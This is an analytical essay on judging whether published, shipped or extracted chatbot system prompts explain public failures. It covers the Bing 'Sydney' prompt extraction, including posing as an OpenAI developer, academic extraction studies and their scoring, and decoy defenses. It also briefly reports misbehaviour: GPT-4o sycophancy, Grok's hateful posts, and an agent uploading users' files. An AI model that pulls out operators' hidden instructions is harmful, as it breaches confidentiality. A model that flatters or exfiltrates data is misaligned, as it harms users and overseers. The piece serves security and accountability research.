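# Published and Leaked System Prompts as Evidence for Explaining Chatbot Failures

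## System prompts and what it takes for one to explain a failure

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a chatbot places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. It typically includes a name for the model, the date, a list of tools and some rules of conduct. When a chatbot fails in public, people look for the cause in its system prompt, sometimes rightly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, and its maker xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the prompt, as VentureBeat reported. But a line in a prompt can also be a response to a problem that already existed. The prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bans mentions of goblins and several other creatures, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company added this line after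 its staff noticed that the model often brought up goblins.

The edit to Grok's prompt was a causal line, one that helps produce the failure. The goblin ban is a corrective instruction, which an operator adds to suppress a behavior the model already shows. The two can look similar in a prompt, but removing a causal line should make the failure rarer, while removing a corrective instruction should make it more common.

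### How the prompt reaches the model

A language model takes in text and continues it. The system prompt is part of that text, and there is no separate control channel. The operator's software stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, lists five roles: system (OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's replies) and tool (the output of programs that the model calls).

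Before each reply, a chat template, which is a set of formatting rules, merges this list into one long text with special markers between the messages. The template also adds text that the developer never typed. In the format OpenAI released with its open models, this includes the current date, the date the model's knowledge ends and a setting for how hard to reason, according to *Chat Templates* from Asimov's Addendum. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model writes its reply by adding tokens to the end. On the next turn, the reply joins the list and the process repeats.

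Some early models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, did not use the markers and received the hidden prompt and the user's query as one joined string (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*). Later models learn during training to recognize the markers and rank the messages. In OpenAI's scheme, a system message outranks a developer message, which outranks a user's. Nothing in the format enforces this ranking, but the trained behavior still depends on the exact format. Asimov's Addendum reports that Llama-2 scored 53.1% with its template and 46.29% without it. So a person who pastes a leaked prompt into another model, or into the right model in the wrong format, is not reproducing the conditions of the public failure.

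With its o1 model, OpenAI began calling the application builder's instructions "developer messages" instead of "system messages", and the *Model Spec* keeps the word "system" for messages from OpenAI. Codex's instructions are therefore a developer prompt in OpenAI's terms, though they would usually be called a system prompt. The distinction matters because OpenAI may insert its own system message into a product that another company has built on its models, so a chatbot can run on two layers of hidden instructions. The company may not know the contents of OpenAI's message or even that it exists.

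### What else goes into an answer

A compact way to write down where an answer comes from is:

answer ~ p(answer | weights, system prompt, conversation, retrieved text, settings)

The tilde means "is a draw from", and the bar means "given". For any fixed inputs to the right of the bar, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the user sees one draw. OpenAI's developer guide therefore calls the output non-deterministic. The same inputs can produce an appalling answer once and an acceptable one the next ten times, so a single screenshot of a failure doesn't show how often it happens.

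Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it, and a system prompt does not change them. Training on large text collections first produces a base model, and post-training then makes it behave like a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT. The base model first learns from ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. One signal may measure correctness and another whether users clicked thumbs-up, and the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the finished model's behavior. If that mix favors flattery, the model will tend to flatter even without an instruction to do so in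 its system prompt.

A model's name does not identify its weights, either. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name within about a year of launching it there. OpenAI's developer guide also warns that different snapshots of models in the same family can give different results.

A system prompt can supply information that a model's weights lack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the prompt for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about a suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 under US export controls. According to the notice, these events came after Claude's training data ended, and Claude's information about them comes "only from this notice".

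The conversation consists of the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the software drops part of the history, and the user may not know which part the model can still read. Retrieved text is whatever the product adds during the conversation, such as search results, files or tool output. Settings include the model's reasoning effort and a cap on the length of its answer.

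The product layer consists of the prompts, search, memory, filters and ordinary code that surround the model in a deployed service. Some of that code acts after the model has finished, so it falls outside the formula. In late 2024, ChatGPT had a failure that even a complete and authentic copy of its system prompt would not have explained. Users found that it broke off with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. Several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false claims by ChatGPT. None of the names caused trouble for developers who reached the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API). OpenAI later said that one of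 its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

Several inputs can also go wrong at once. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to a changed default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt line against wordiness. In the formula, these are faults in the settings, the conversation and the system prompt, respectively. Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves "were not to blame". Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. A reader who had only the prompt would have found the line about wordiness and might well have taken it for the whole explanation.

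### How prompts become public

Prompt extraction means getting a chatbot to output its system prompt through conversation. It is possible because the model receives the prompt and the conversation as one text, so it can repeat the prompt like any other passage. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, used the technique on Microsoft's new Bing Chat and obtained a list of rules for a chatbot codenamed "Sydney". The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* (2023) reported the rules but cautioned that they might be outdated or hallucinated.

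Prompts also come out in files that a company ships to its customers. In August 2024, a Reddit user found what looked like the prompts for Apple's AI features in a folder of a macOS test release. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, reproduces one of them, which has a placeholder for the marker that opens a system message, followed by ordinary English addressed to an assistant. A much larger leak, which Anthropic confirmed, came in March 2026, when the company mistakenly uploaded the source code of Claude Code to a public software registry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, put it at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The files included the "harness", the software around the model that contains its instructions, but not the model's weights.

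A leaked prompt is one that gets out in either of these ways, without the operator's decision. A published prompt is one the operator released itself. Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's consumer apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the May 2025 episode. OpenAI posted the Codex prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Gizmodo found the ban it reported in *'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

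When a company publishes a system prompt, we know who wrote it, but the text may be incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for Claude's prompts, states that for current models it covers one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats. Shipped files can be very complete, but a file may belong to a feature that nobody has switched on. Extracted prompts come from a live service, though their wording may be inaccurate.

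### Five questions

Between having a prompt and having an explanation there are five things to find out.

1. Is the text genuine? A model that gets a request for its prompt can invent one. Zhang and colleagues note that language models write plausible prompts of about the same quality as human ones, and that for most commercial services nobody outside has a true copy to compare. Such an invention is a confabulated prompt. Anything that it seems to explain, it explains by accident.

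2. Was the text in use at the time? Operators revise prompts often and run several versions side by side. The right text for a different week, or for chats without web search, may lack the line that mattered or contain one that the failing model never received.

3. Does the model follow it? An instruction is an input that shifts probabilities, and some instructions shift them very little. One of the Bing Chat rules that Liu extracted forbade the chatbot to reveal the name Sydney. If the text is genuine, the extraction was itself a breach of the text.

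4. Does the failure change when someone removes the line? Engineers call this ablation: take out one component, leave the rest alone and measure the difference. Operators can do it properly because they hold the other inputs. Outsiders usually have to make do with an approximation, though Codex is an exception, since OpenAI published a command that starts it without the goblin ban.

5. Did the line come before the failure or in response to it? Dates matter more here than wording. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the Sunday night to limit the damage, a day before it began to restore the older model. Anyone who obtained the prompt that Monday was reading a reaction to the failure.

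A dated series of prompts is far more useful than a single prompt for answering the last of these questions. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared successive versions and found a long new section against quoting lyrics. It had appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on timing alone. Another new line tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which Willison connects with a common complaint about its style. This looks like a corrective instruction, which suggests that the model tends to overuse these words without it.

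An instruction that corrects one failure can also cause another. The Claude Code line against wordiness was meant to curb long answers, but it hurt the quality of the code. "Causal" and "corrective" describe a line's relation to a particular failure, so the label has to be justified separately for each failure.

### Contributing to a failure and being enough for it

Even a line that passes all five tests may explain less than it seems to. Suppose that, with everything else equal, a failure turns up in 2 of every 1,000 answers without a certain line and in 40 of every 1,000 with it (the numbers are invented). The line contributed, since the failure is twenty times as common with it. But it was not sufficient, because 960 of every 1,000 answers with the line were fine. The 40 failures also depended on something in the conversations, the model's weights, or chance. To be sufficient, a line would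 have to cause the failure nearly every time, across the range of conversations and retrieved text that the product ordinarily handles.

Removing a line from the prompt tests only whether it contributed to the failure. If two lines do harm only in combination, deleting either one fixes the problem, so whoever deletes one may mistake it for the whole cause. In its account of Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that the line against wordiness hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". InfoQ (2026) reports a modest 3% drop in quality, which showed up only in broader ablations, after weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong.

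Grok's second scandal of 2025, in July, shows how much the effect of system prompt lines can depend on the other inputs. A statement from Grok's account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, listed three "operative lines" identified through ablation. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which would have favored polite replies in a polite thread. According to the statement, the three lines caused harm "in certain circumstances", when users' prompts or earlier posts in the thread already leaned toward hateful material.

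## How an extracted prompt is shown to be genuine

Microsoft announced its new Bing on Tuesday, February 7, 2023. By Wednesday Kevin Liu had a list of the chatbot's hidden rules, and six days later Microsoft acknowledged the list as its own. Each event in between removed a different reason to doubt that the list was genuine.

### The Sydney rules

Liu asked, in effect, for the text that came before the conversation. Besides the codename Sydney and the ban on revealing it, the reply contained rules for ordinary conversation. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), Sydney was to say "This is Bing" only at the start and to give answers that were "informative, visual, logical, and actionable". Other rules covered copyrighted books and songs, and jokes that could hurt a group of people. Willison (2023) quotes a rule requiring Sydney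 to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

At this stage the evidence was one student's transcript. The text was detailed and suited the product, but a fabricated prompt usually would suit it too. Liu remarked that the date in the text was odd. According to The Decoder, he also found that the chatbot produced similar text each time. The model was therefore probably not generating a new prompt for each request, though it could still have been repeating the same fabricated one.

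On Thursday Marvin von Hagen, another university student, obtained the list by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Ars Technica took this as proof that the list was not a hallucination, which goes a little too far. The match is evidence against the possibility that the model composed a document to fit the wording of Liu's request, since von Hagen's very different request should then have produced a different document. But both students were questioning the same model, so both requests could have drawn out the same text stored in its weights. Bing Chat could also search the web, where Liu's findings were already circulating.

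On February 14, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that the rules were genuine and "part of an evolving list of controls". BGR reported that Microsoft also said Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat project. This was a different kind of evidence because Microsoft could check the real file. But the list was changing, so Roulston's statement doesn't confirm every line of every version in circulation.

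People continued to dispute how much of the text was real. In *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a Microsoft manager had described the leaked versions as lacking the prompt's example dialogues. The leaks also mentioned commands for updating and deleting that, in this commenter's view, the chatbot could not have had. The commenter concluded that the leaks were useless as evidence. Even if a leaked prompt names the underlying model as GPT-4 and that later turns out to be correct, the real prompt might not have mentioned the model, and the chatbot might have made the same guess as everyone else.

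Another commenter had reproduced the text many times without any visible web search, and reported that it changed when Microsoft updated Bing. Memorized text would not have changed unless someone had retrained the model. A third commenter extracted one of the missing example dialogues. The leaks were therefore incomplete and may have contained inventions, but much of the text was real. One of the commenters proposed asking in different ways and seeing what varied. This was a sensible way to separate the real text from any invented text, and researchers have since turned it into a measurement.

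### Scoring extractions against known prompts

Liu and von Hagen had nothing to compare their text with until Microsoft commented. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by trying to extract prompts they had set themselves. They gave secret prompts to 11 language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama-2-chat and Vicuna. The prompts came from three collections: 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 opening messages from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 role descriptions, such as one for a food critic. The models are long out of date, but the scoring is still instructive.

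They used two measures. An exact match requires every sentence of the true prompt to appear word for word somewhere in the guess. An approximate match is more forgiving:

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

Here p is the true prompt, g is the guess, and LCS is the longest series of tokens that p and g share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The guess succeeds if this series contains at least 90% of the prompt's tokens. The looser measure was meant to tolerate trivial differences such as capitalization and spacing.

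The success rate depends heavily on whether a guess must match the prompt exactly or only approximately. Averaged over the three collections, 86.0% of the guesses from GPT-4 matched approximately and 63.3% exactly. For the smallest Llama-2-chat model on the role descriptions, 76.5% matched approximately and 14.4% exactly.

Both scores require the true prompt, so Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the score from agreement between attempts when the true prompt is unavailable. They made up to 105 requests for each prompt. The classifier, a small language model called DeBERTa, learned to predict what share of the true prompt an extraction contained by comparing it with the other extractions. They took the extraction with the highest estimate as their final guess and counted it as confident if the estimate was above 90%.

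The classifier's precision, the share of its confident guesses that were correct, was above 90% on all three collections for every model plotted except Alpaca-7B, an early and weak model, for which it was 80%. This supports the idea that real text recurs while errors vary from one attempt to the next. But every model in the experiment had a secret prompt, so the classifier was never tested on a model that had no prompt and described itself the same way each time.

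### What a 90% match can leave out

An extraction that recovers 180 of a prompt's 200 tokens in the right order scores 90% and counts as a success. The missing 20 tokens are about 15 English words, which is enough for a complete instruction. One of the three lines blamed in a statement on Grok's account in July 2025, about reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering, could fit in that gap. A reader of the extracted text would conclude that the prompt contained no such instruction and look for the cause of the failure in training.

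A much smaller error can also mislead, as a real example in the data of Zhang and colleagues shows. The true prompt's instruction was to label a number "Good" if it was "greater than or equal to 0.5". The extracted version had "greater than 0.5" and scored 90.9%. The two versions require opposite answers for an input of exactly 0.5. If the service labeled 0.5 as "Good", someone with only the extracted text would wrongly conclude that the model had disobeyed its prompt.

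Both measures also check only whether the prompt's words appear in the guess, so extra text in the guess does not count against it. One guess counted as an exact match even though two of its four sentences came from the extraction request. An invented rule added to the end of a true prompt would also pass, which is a problem when the purpose is to find the rule that caused a failure.

Zhang and colleagues also asked commercial chatbots for their prompts in other languages and translated the replies back. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could compare the result with a prompt that had been public for about a week. The extraction lacked three sentences that anyone studying how Claude handled politics would have needed, about helping to express widely held views, stereotyping and controversial topics. It also contained an extra sentence about not opening links. Several languages gave the same result,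 so the researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. However, the missing sentences would also be absent in every language if the model consistently omitted them.

### Forty-one models and a consistency score

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to show that extracted prompts are genuine without known prompts to compare them with. In January 2026, its software agent questioned 41 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The agent chose from 28 strategies and learned which ones worked on each model.

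The researchers converted each extraction into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean much the same. The researchers measured the similarity between extractions from repeated uses of the same strategy and between extractions from different strategies, then averaged the two to get a consistency score. They counted an extraction as successful if this score was 0.7 or above.

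All 41 models passed at the similarity threshold of 0.7, but only 73.2% would have passed at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. The 0.7 threshold is also generous because generic descriptions can exceed it. To illustrate the method, Zheng and colleagues compare two self-descriptions from an imaginary model, both about being helpful, harmless and honest and declining illegal requests. The two texts have a similarity of 0.891, though assistants from a dozen companies could have written either one.

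They also offer better evidence. Their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published, and included its markup and details of xAI's products. For Claude Code, they compared the prompt of one subagent, a helper that explores files, with text that others had unpacked from the software Anthropic ships to users. The similarity was 0.94, and both versions had the same ban on creating, modifying or deleting files. Both extractions were successful, but in both cases there was certainly a hidden prompt to find.

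They also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt, measured over the course of conversations in which the true prompt was known. (The figure for Claude Code is also 0.94, by coincidence.) They infer from this that high consistency scores "reliably indicate accurate extraction". But a correlation shows only that two numbers rise and fall together, and it could be just as high if accuracy were always much lower than consistency.

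A controlled test suggests that an extraction's resemblance to the real prompt often lags behind its consistency. The test measured how closely extractions from four models resembled a known prompt that the models had been given without any protection. The table shows those results beside the consistency scores from the main study.

| Model | Consistency, true prompt unknown | Similarity to a known prompt |
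|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.874 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version in the first test) | 0.828 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.909 | 0.790 |

The columns come from separate tests with different prompts, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. But similarity is lower than consistency in every row, and Claude Opus 4.5 has the second-highest consistency and the lowest similarity. Even the scores in the right-hand column may be too high, because Zheng and colleagues based the "known" prompts on what the models had said about themselves in the main study. A model that ignored the planted prompt and gave its usual self-description would therefore have scored fairly well.

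### When a model repeats an invention

Agreement between attempts counts as evidence only to the extent that inventions would disagree. In terms of probability:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | real prompt) / P(agreement | invention)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a real prompt passes the consistency test 95% of the time, and that the text is equally likely to be real or invented before the test. If invented prompts pass only 5% of the time, a text that passes is 95% likely to be real. If they pass 80% of the time, it is only 54% likely to be real, barely more than the 50% before the test.

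The second case seems closer to the truth for many of the 41 models. Zheng and colleagues classed only Grok's extraction, 2% of the total, as verbatim. They classed 29% as detailed descriptions, and the other 68% gave little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines. Post-training teaches a chatbot to describe itself in such terms, so it can do so on request whether or not they appear in a system prompt. Because the description comes from the weights, it will be much the same each time.

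Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on the strategy. It still passed, with a consistency score of 0.770, and the results list its "identity" among the recovered parts of its prompt. A company is unlikely to tell its own model that a rival built it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the confusion to training data that included outputs from other companies' models, which is surely right and means that this part of the "prompt" came from training. They concede in their limitations that, where no public prompt exists, consistency measures agreement across attempts, not accuracy.

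In some cases, there may have been no prompt to recover. A company's chat app comes with a system prompt, but a developer who calls a model through an API normally supplies one. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, also used OpenRouter, and their program sent a system prompt of their own with every request. If the caller sends none, the model may have no instructions except whatever the chat template or the provider adds. Grok's near-verbatim reply suggests that xAI does add text. It is hard to see who would have written a secret prompt for a volunteer's modified version of an open model.

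Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 turns of conversation to extract a prompt from closed models and 1.3 from modified open ones, which they attribute to the greater investment in safety behind closed models. But a model with no hidden prompt will also describe itself at the first request. Claude Opus 4.5 at first denied having a system prompt. The researchers recorded a partial result, kept going, and counted a later five-turn conversation as a success, though the denial may have been true. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the last of 11 turns asked for a complete template that was understood to be fictional. The result may well resemble OpenAI's instructions, but fiction would also be a normal response to that request.

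Their tests on finished products avoid this problem, since a command-line assistant certainly has a prompt. They could check the extractions against the source for two open-source assistants, and the similarity was 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for the command-line version of Codex. At a similarity of 0.671, the recovered text may lack a particular sentence, such as the ban on goblins.

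### Similar meaning, opposite instruction

Even a very high similarity score may not show that an extracted line gives the model the same instruction as the original. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true prompt tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and write a summary. In one supposed extraction, the agent "must refuse" to do each of these things. This version scores 84.00 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in word order much as Zhang's approximate match does, and 96.72 on BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. A second version, which keeps the original meaning but rephrases it in a structured format, scores lower on both measures, at 27.27 and 86.53.

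Zheng and colleagues used a different measure, and the example doesn't show that theirs would fail in the same way. But any score for a whole text gives little weight to one small word, and explanations of failures often depend on a small word or phrase, such as a "not", an "or equal to", or an exception at the end of a rule.

This problem is worse for long prompts. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, count an extraction as successful at a similarity of 0.9, which is much stricter than 0.7. With three open models, they got fewer word-for-word matches for long prompts than for short ones, while similarity stayed high for both. Li and colleagues say commercial prompts are 4,000 tokens or more. An extraction of a 4,000-token prompt could miss 400 tokens and still pass a 90% test.

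Li and colleagues prefer to compare whole sentences and look for important terms. They also propose running the model with the recovered prompt and checking whether it behaves as it does with the real one. These are improvements for security researchers, who want to measure how much has leaked. Someone explaining a failure needs only the exact wording of one line and some reason to trust it.

### Details that a model could not guess

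The best reason to trust an extracted line is that the model could not have made it up. Serpa and colleagues put a random string of 16 letters and digits in the system prompt, told each model to protect it, and counted only exact reproductions. This rule required no similarity threshold, and a model that merely described itself would fail. Each position had 62 possible characters, giving 62^16 possible strings, or about 5 × 10^28, so a model could not realistically guess the right one. They extracted the string from 296 of 363 models.

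Outsiders can't plant a string in a company's prompt, but real prompts contain details that can be used in a similar way. One is a correct current date, because it falls after the model's training data ends. The Claude 3 prompt that Zhang and colleagues extracted gave the date as Wednesday, March 13, 2024, and Claude's knowledge cutoff as August 2023, so the date must have come from the text in front of the model. An unpublicized codename can also be evidence if it appears elsewhere. The page for Marcus's *what did they know and when did they* links to a Microsoft forum thread, apparently from 2021, about a Bing chatbot named Sydney. Changes that coincide with a product update, like those the LessWrong commenter noticed, are even harder to fake.

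Confirming one detail in an extracted prompt doesn't show that the text around it is genuine, because a model could copy a real date and invent the rule that follows it. An odd detail also doesn't prove that a prompt is fake, since Liu's text had an odd date and Microsoft still confirmed the text.

A company could also defeat most of these checks by adding a decoy, a false prompt that the model gives out in place of the real one. Consistency is less useful for detecting a decoy than a confabulation, because a decoy is real text in the model's input and the model can repeat it word for word to different people, in different languages and by different routes. The decoy could even include the correct date. *PSM* (2025), a paper on defenses against extraction, tests a version in which the decoy comes before the true prompt, and Li and colleagues included dummy prompts in the harder part of their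 2026 test set. These are laboratory tests, and confabulation is the more likely problem with a leaked prompt, but even perfect agreement between extractions does not rule out a decoy.

### Ranking the confirmations

The following kinds of evidence can support an extracted prompt, ordered from strongest to weakest. The ranking concerns only whether the operator wrote the text, not whether the text was in use at the time of a failure.

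| Confirmation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1. It matches, word for word, a text that the operator has published or shipped | Whether that text is complete |
| 2. The operator confirms the extraction | Which lines and which version the statement covers |
| 3. It contains details that the model could not have guessed or learned in training | Everything except those details |
| 4. Different people obtain the same wording by different routes | Memorized text, decoys and copies found on the web |
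| 5. Repeated attempts agree in meaning | Stable inventions and the exact wording |
| 6. The chatbot has produced it once | Nearly everything |

The operator's confirmation ranks second because a spokesperson usually vouches for a document in general, while a file can be checked line by line. The fourth and fifth rows also differ more than they may appear to. Two general descriptions of a helpful assistant will agree by default, but a word-for-word match across forty rules needs an explanation, even if the explanation is that the prompt is a decoy. A chatbot's account of why it misbehaved, such as Grok's May 2025 account of its instructions, ranks last unless something outside the conversation supports it.

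Some lines of an extracted prompt can be better verified than others. Microsoft confirmed the rule requiring Sydney to keep its codename secret, and separately acknowledged the codename. The only evidence for the commands for updating and deleting was the chatbot's own output, so an explanation of Bing Chat's behavior that relied on them would have been much weaker than one that relied on the codename rule.

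## Whether the text obtained was the text in use

A leaked prompt can be genuine but have nothing to do with a failure, because the product may not use it. In February 2025, the code editor Windsurf had a reputation online for a quirky system prompt. *Leaked Windsurf prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes how Willison installed the program, searched its files for the word "cancer", and found the instructions. In the prompt, the model was an expert coder who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and Codeium, the company behind Windsurf, would pay $1 billion for a job well done. Andy Zhang, a Windsurf engineer, replied that the text was "purely for r&d" and that nothing in production used it.

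Codeium almost certainly wrote this text, since it was in Codeium's own software. But programs often contain text that their code never sends to a model. If Windsurf had behaved strangely that month, this prompt would have been a tempting explanation and, by Zhang's account, a wrong one. Zhang's account is the only evidence that the prompt was not in use, and a company has an obvious reason to disown an embarrassing prompt. A better check is to intercept what the program sends while it is running, as Willison did with Claude Code in October 2025. Interception captures the text that leaves the user's computer, but not anything the company's servers add later.

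### One model, several prompts

The same model can receive different instructions in different products, and in different modes of one product. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, runs on custom system instructions, including one not to do the user's homework. Someone investigating why ChatGPT refused to answer a homework question would need to know whether study mode was on.

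OpenAI can add a hidden message to a developer's own prompt, and GPT-5 appears to have had one. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt. It answered correctly, so some hidden text must have contained the date. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French, which means the new prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

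Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seemed to be the hidden text, which set the "desired oververbosity" of answers at 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. When Willison asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, it answered that the setting was about 3. This answer only modestly supports the extracted text, because the question contained the unusual word and 3 is a natural guess for a model that tends to be concise. If the text is accurate, a developer could have searched their own prompt for the reason GPT-5's answers were so short and found nothing.

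The instructions can also depend on what the user asks for. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made it less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, as Willison (2026) reported in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Users would not see these safeguards, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *"Trust Us" Is Not a Control Surface*. The methods included "prompt modification" and steering vectors, which act on a model's internal activity rather than its prompt. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Under the original policy, two people using the same model on the same day could have had different prompts without knowing it.

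### Text that arrives during a conversation

Some instructions reach the model only after the conversation has started. Anthropic's *System prompts for Claude Fable 5* (2026) names six reminders and warnings that the company may send when a classifier (an automatic detector) fires or another condition is met. They include an ethics reminder and a cyber warning. Anthropic attaches another, the long-conversation reminder, to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions in a long chat.

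A person who extracts the prompt at the start of a chat will therefore miss the reminder. The published prompt mentions it but doesn't give its wording. If Claude's manner changed abruptly after a hundred messages, the reminder would be an obvious possible cause, but the opening prompt would be of little help in checking. The prompt also warns Claude that users can add text to their messages that falsely claims to come from Anthropic. An outsider reading a supposed reminder in a shared transcript likewise can't be sure that it came from Anthropic.

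Codex has also inserted text, but outsiders can read it. In April 2026, OpenAI added a command that keeps the agent working until it judges its goal complete or uses up its token budget. Willison found that the feature relied mainly on two prompt files, which the software injects at the end of a turn.

### What companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025. Only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies did not.

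Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, with dated entries on a page for each model. It does not include the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work, or the descriptions of tools that Claude receives in the apps. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Claude for these descriptions and got a list of 23 tools, for tasks ranging from web search to displaying recipes. If Claude uses the wrong tool, the cause may be in one of those descriptions. Anthropic later added a notice about unpublished versions to its index page. Readers of an earlier copy, which lacked the notice, could easily have assumed that the published text applied to every chat in the apps.

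xAI's collection on GitHub was broader in one respect, since it included text that the company adds to requests made through its API. But it depended on staff posting each change by hand, and Willison noticed in July 2025 that instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts did not appear in the published history. In September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI showed that the company had last updated the collection on November 18, 2025, although it had updated other projects that same month. It's possible that Grok's prompts had not changed for almost ten months, but it seems more likely that xAI had stopped posting them. By April 2026, Willison was already calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products.

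xAI did release the full code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026. Willison (2026) presumed that this was an attempt to regain trust after users found the agent uploading whole directories of their files to xAI's servers.

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's prompts private but develops Codex in the open. Outsiders can read Codex's instructions for a particular model, such as the goblin ban for GPT-5.5, and the code that sends them. This is more useful than a prompt alone because the code shows when each piece of text goes to the model. It wouldn't show a message that OpenAI added on its own servers, like the one that gave GPT-5 the date.

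### Rules on disclosure

Governments have begun to ask for system prompts, but mainly for officials to read. In the United States, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 23, 2025) set truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply them. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal procurement policy.

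Under this guidance, agencies must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. System prompts are on a second list, of information that an agency may request if it decides it needs more. That list also covers prompts added by a vendor that did not develop the model. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied the guidance to the department's contracts that May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

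It does not require vendors to publish their prompts. The neutrality principle gives them a reason to consider doing so, because it allows developers to build in partisan judgments if these are "readily accessible to the end user".

The Future of Life Institute quotes a measure in the European Union's AI Code of Practice that requires companies that sign the code to include "the system prompt" in a report on each model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and signing is voluntary. The wording implies that each model has one system prompt, but a model that runs in several products rarely has only one.

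### Comparing dated versions

When a company publishes dated prompts, an outsider can compare the last version before a failure with the first one after it. Willison has automated this for Claude. A program checks Anthropic's pages once a day and stores the prompts on GitHub as a series of revisions, each back-dated to match the original. An OpenAI model summarizes the changes, partly because Willison did not trust Claude to summarize instructions that might be influencing it.

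Prompt diffs are most informative when only the prompt changed. On November 19, 2025, Anthropic added a line to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both already in service, saying that Claude need not apologize to people who are unnecessarily rude (Willison, 2025). If users had found Claude less apologetic that week, the new line would have been a likely explanation. But even a published series may have gaps. Willison's September 2026 description of the page for Haiku 4.5 mentioned prompts from October 2025 and January 2026 but none from November. Willison may have left out an entry, but anyone relying on the page would want to compare it with saved copies.

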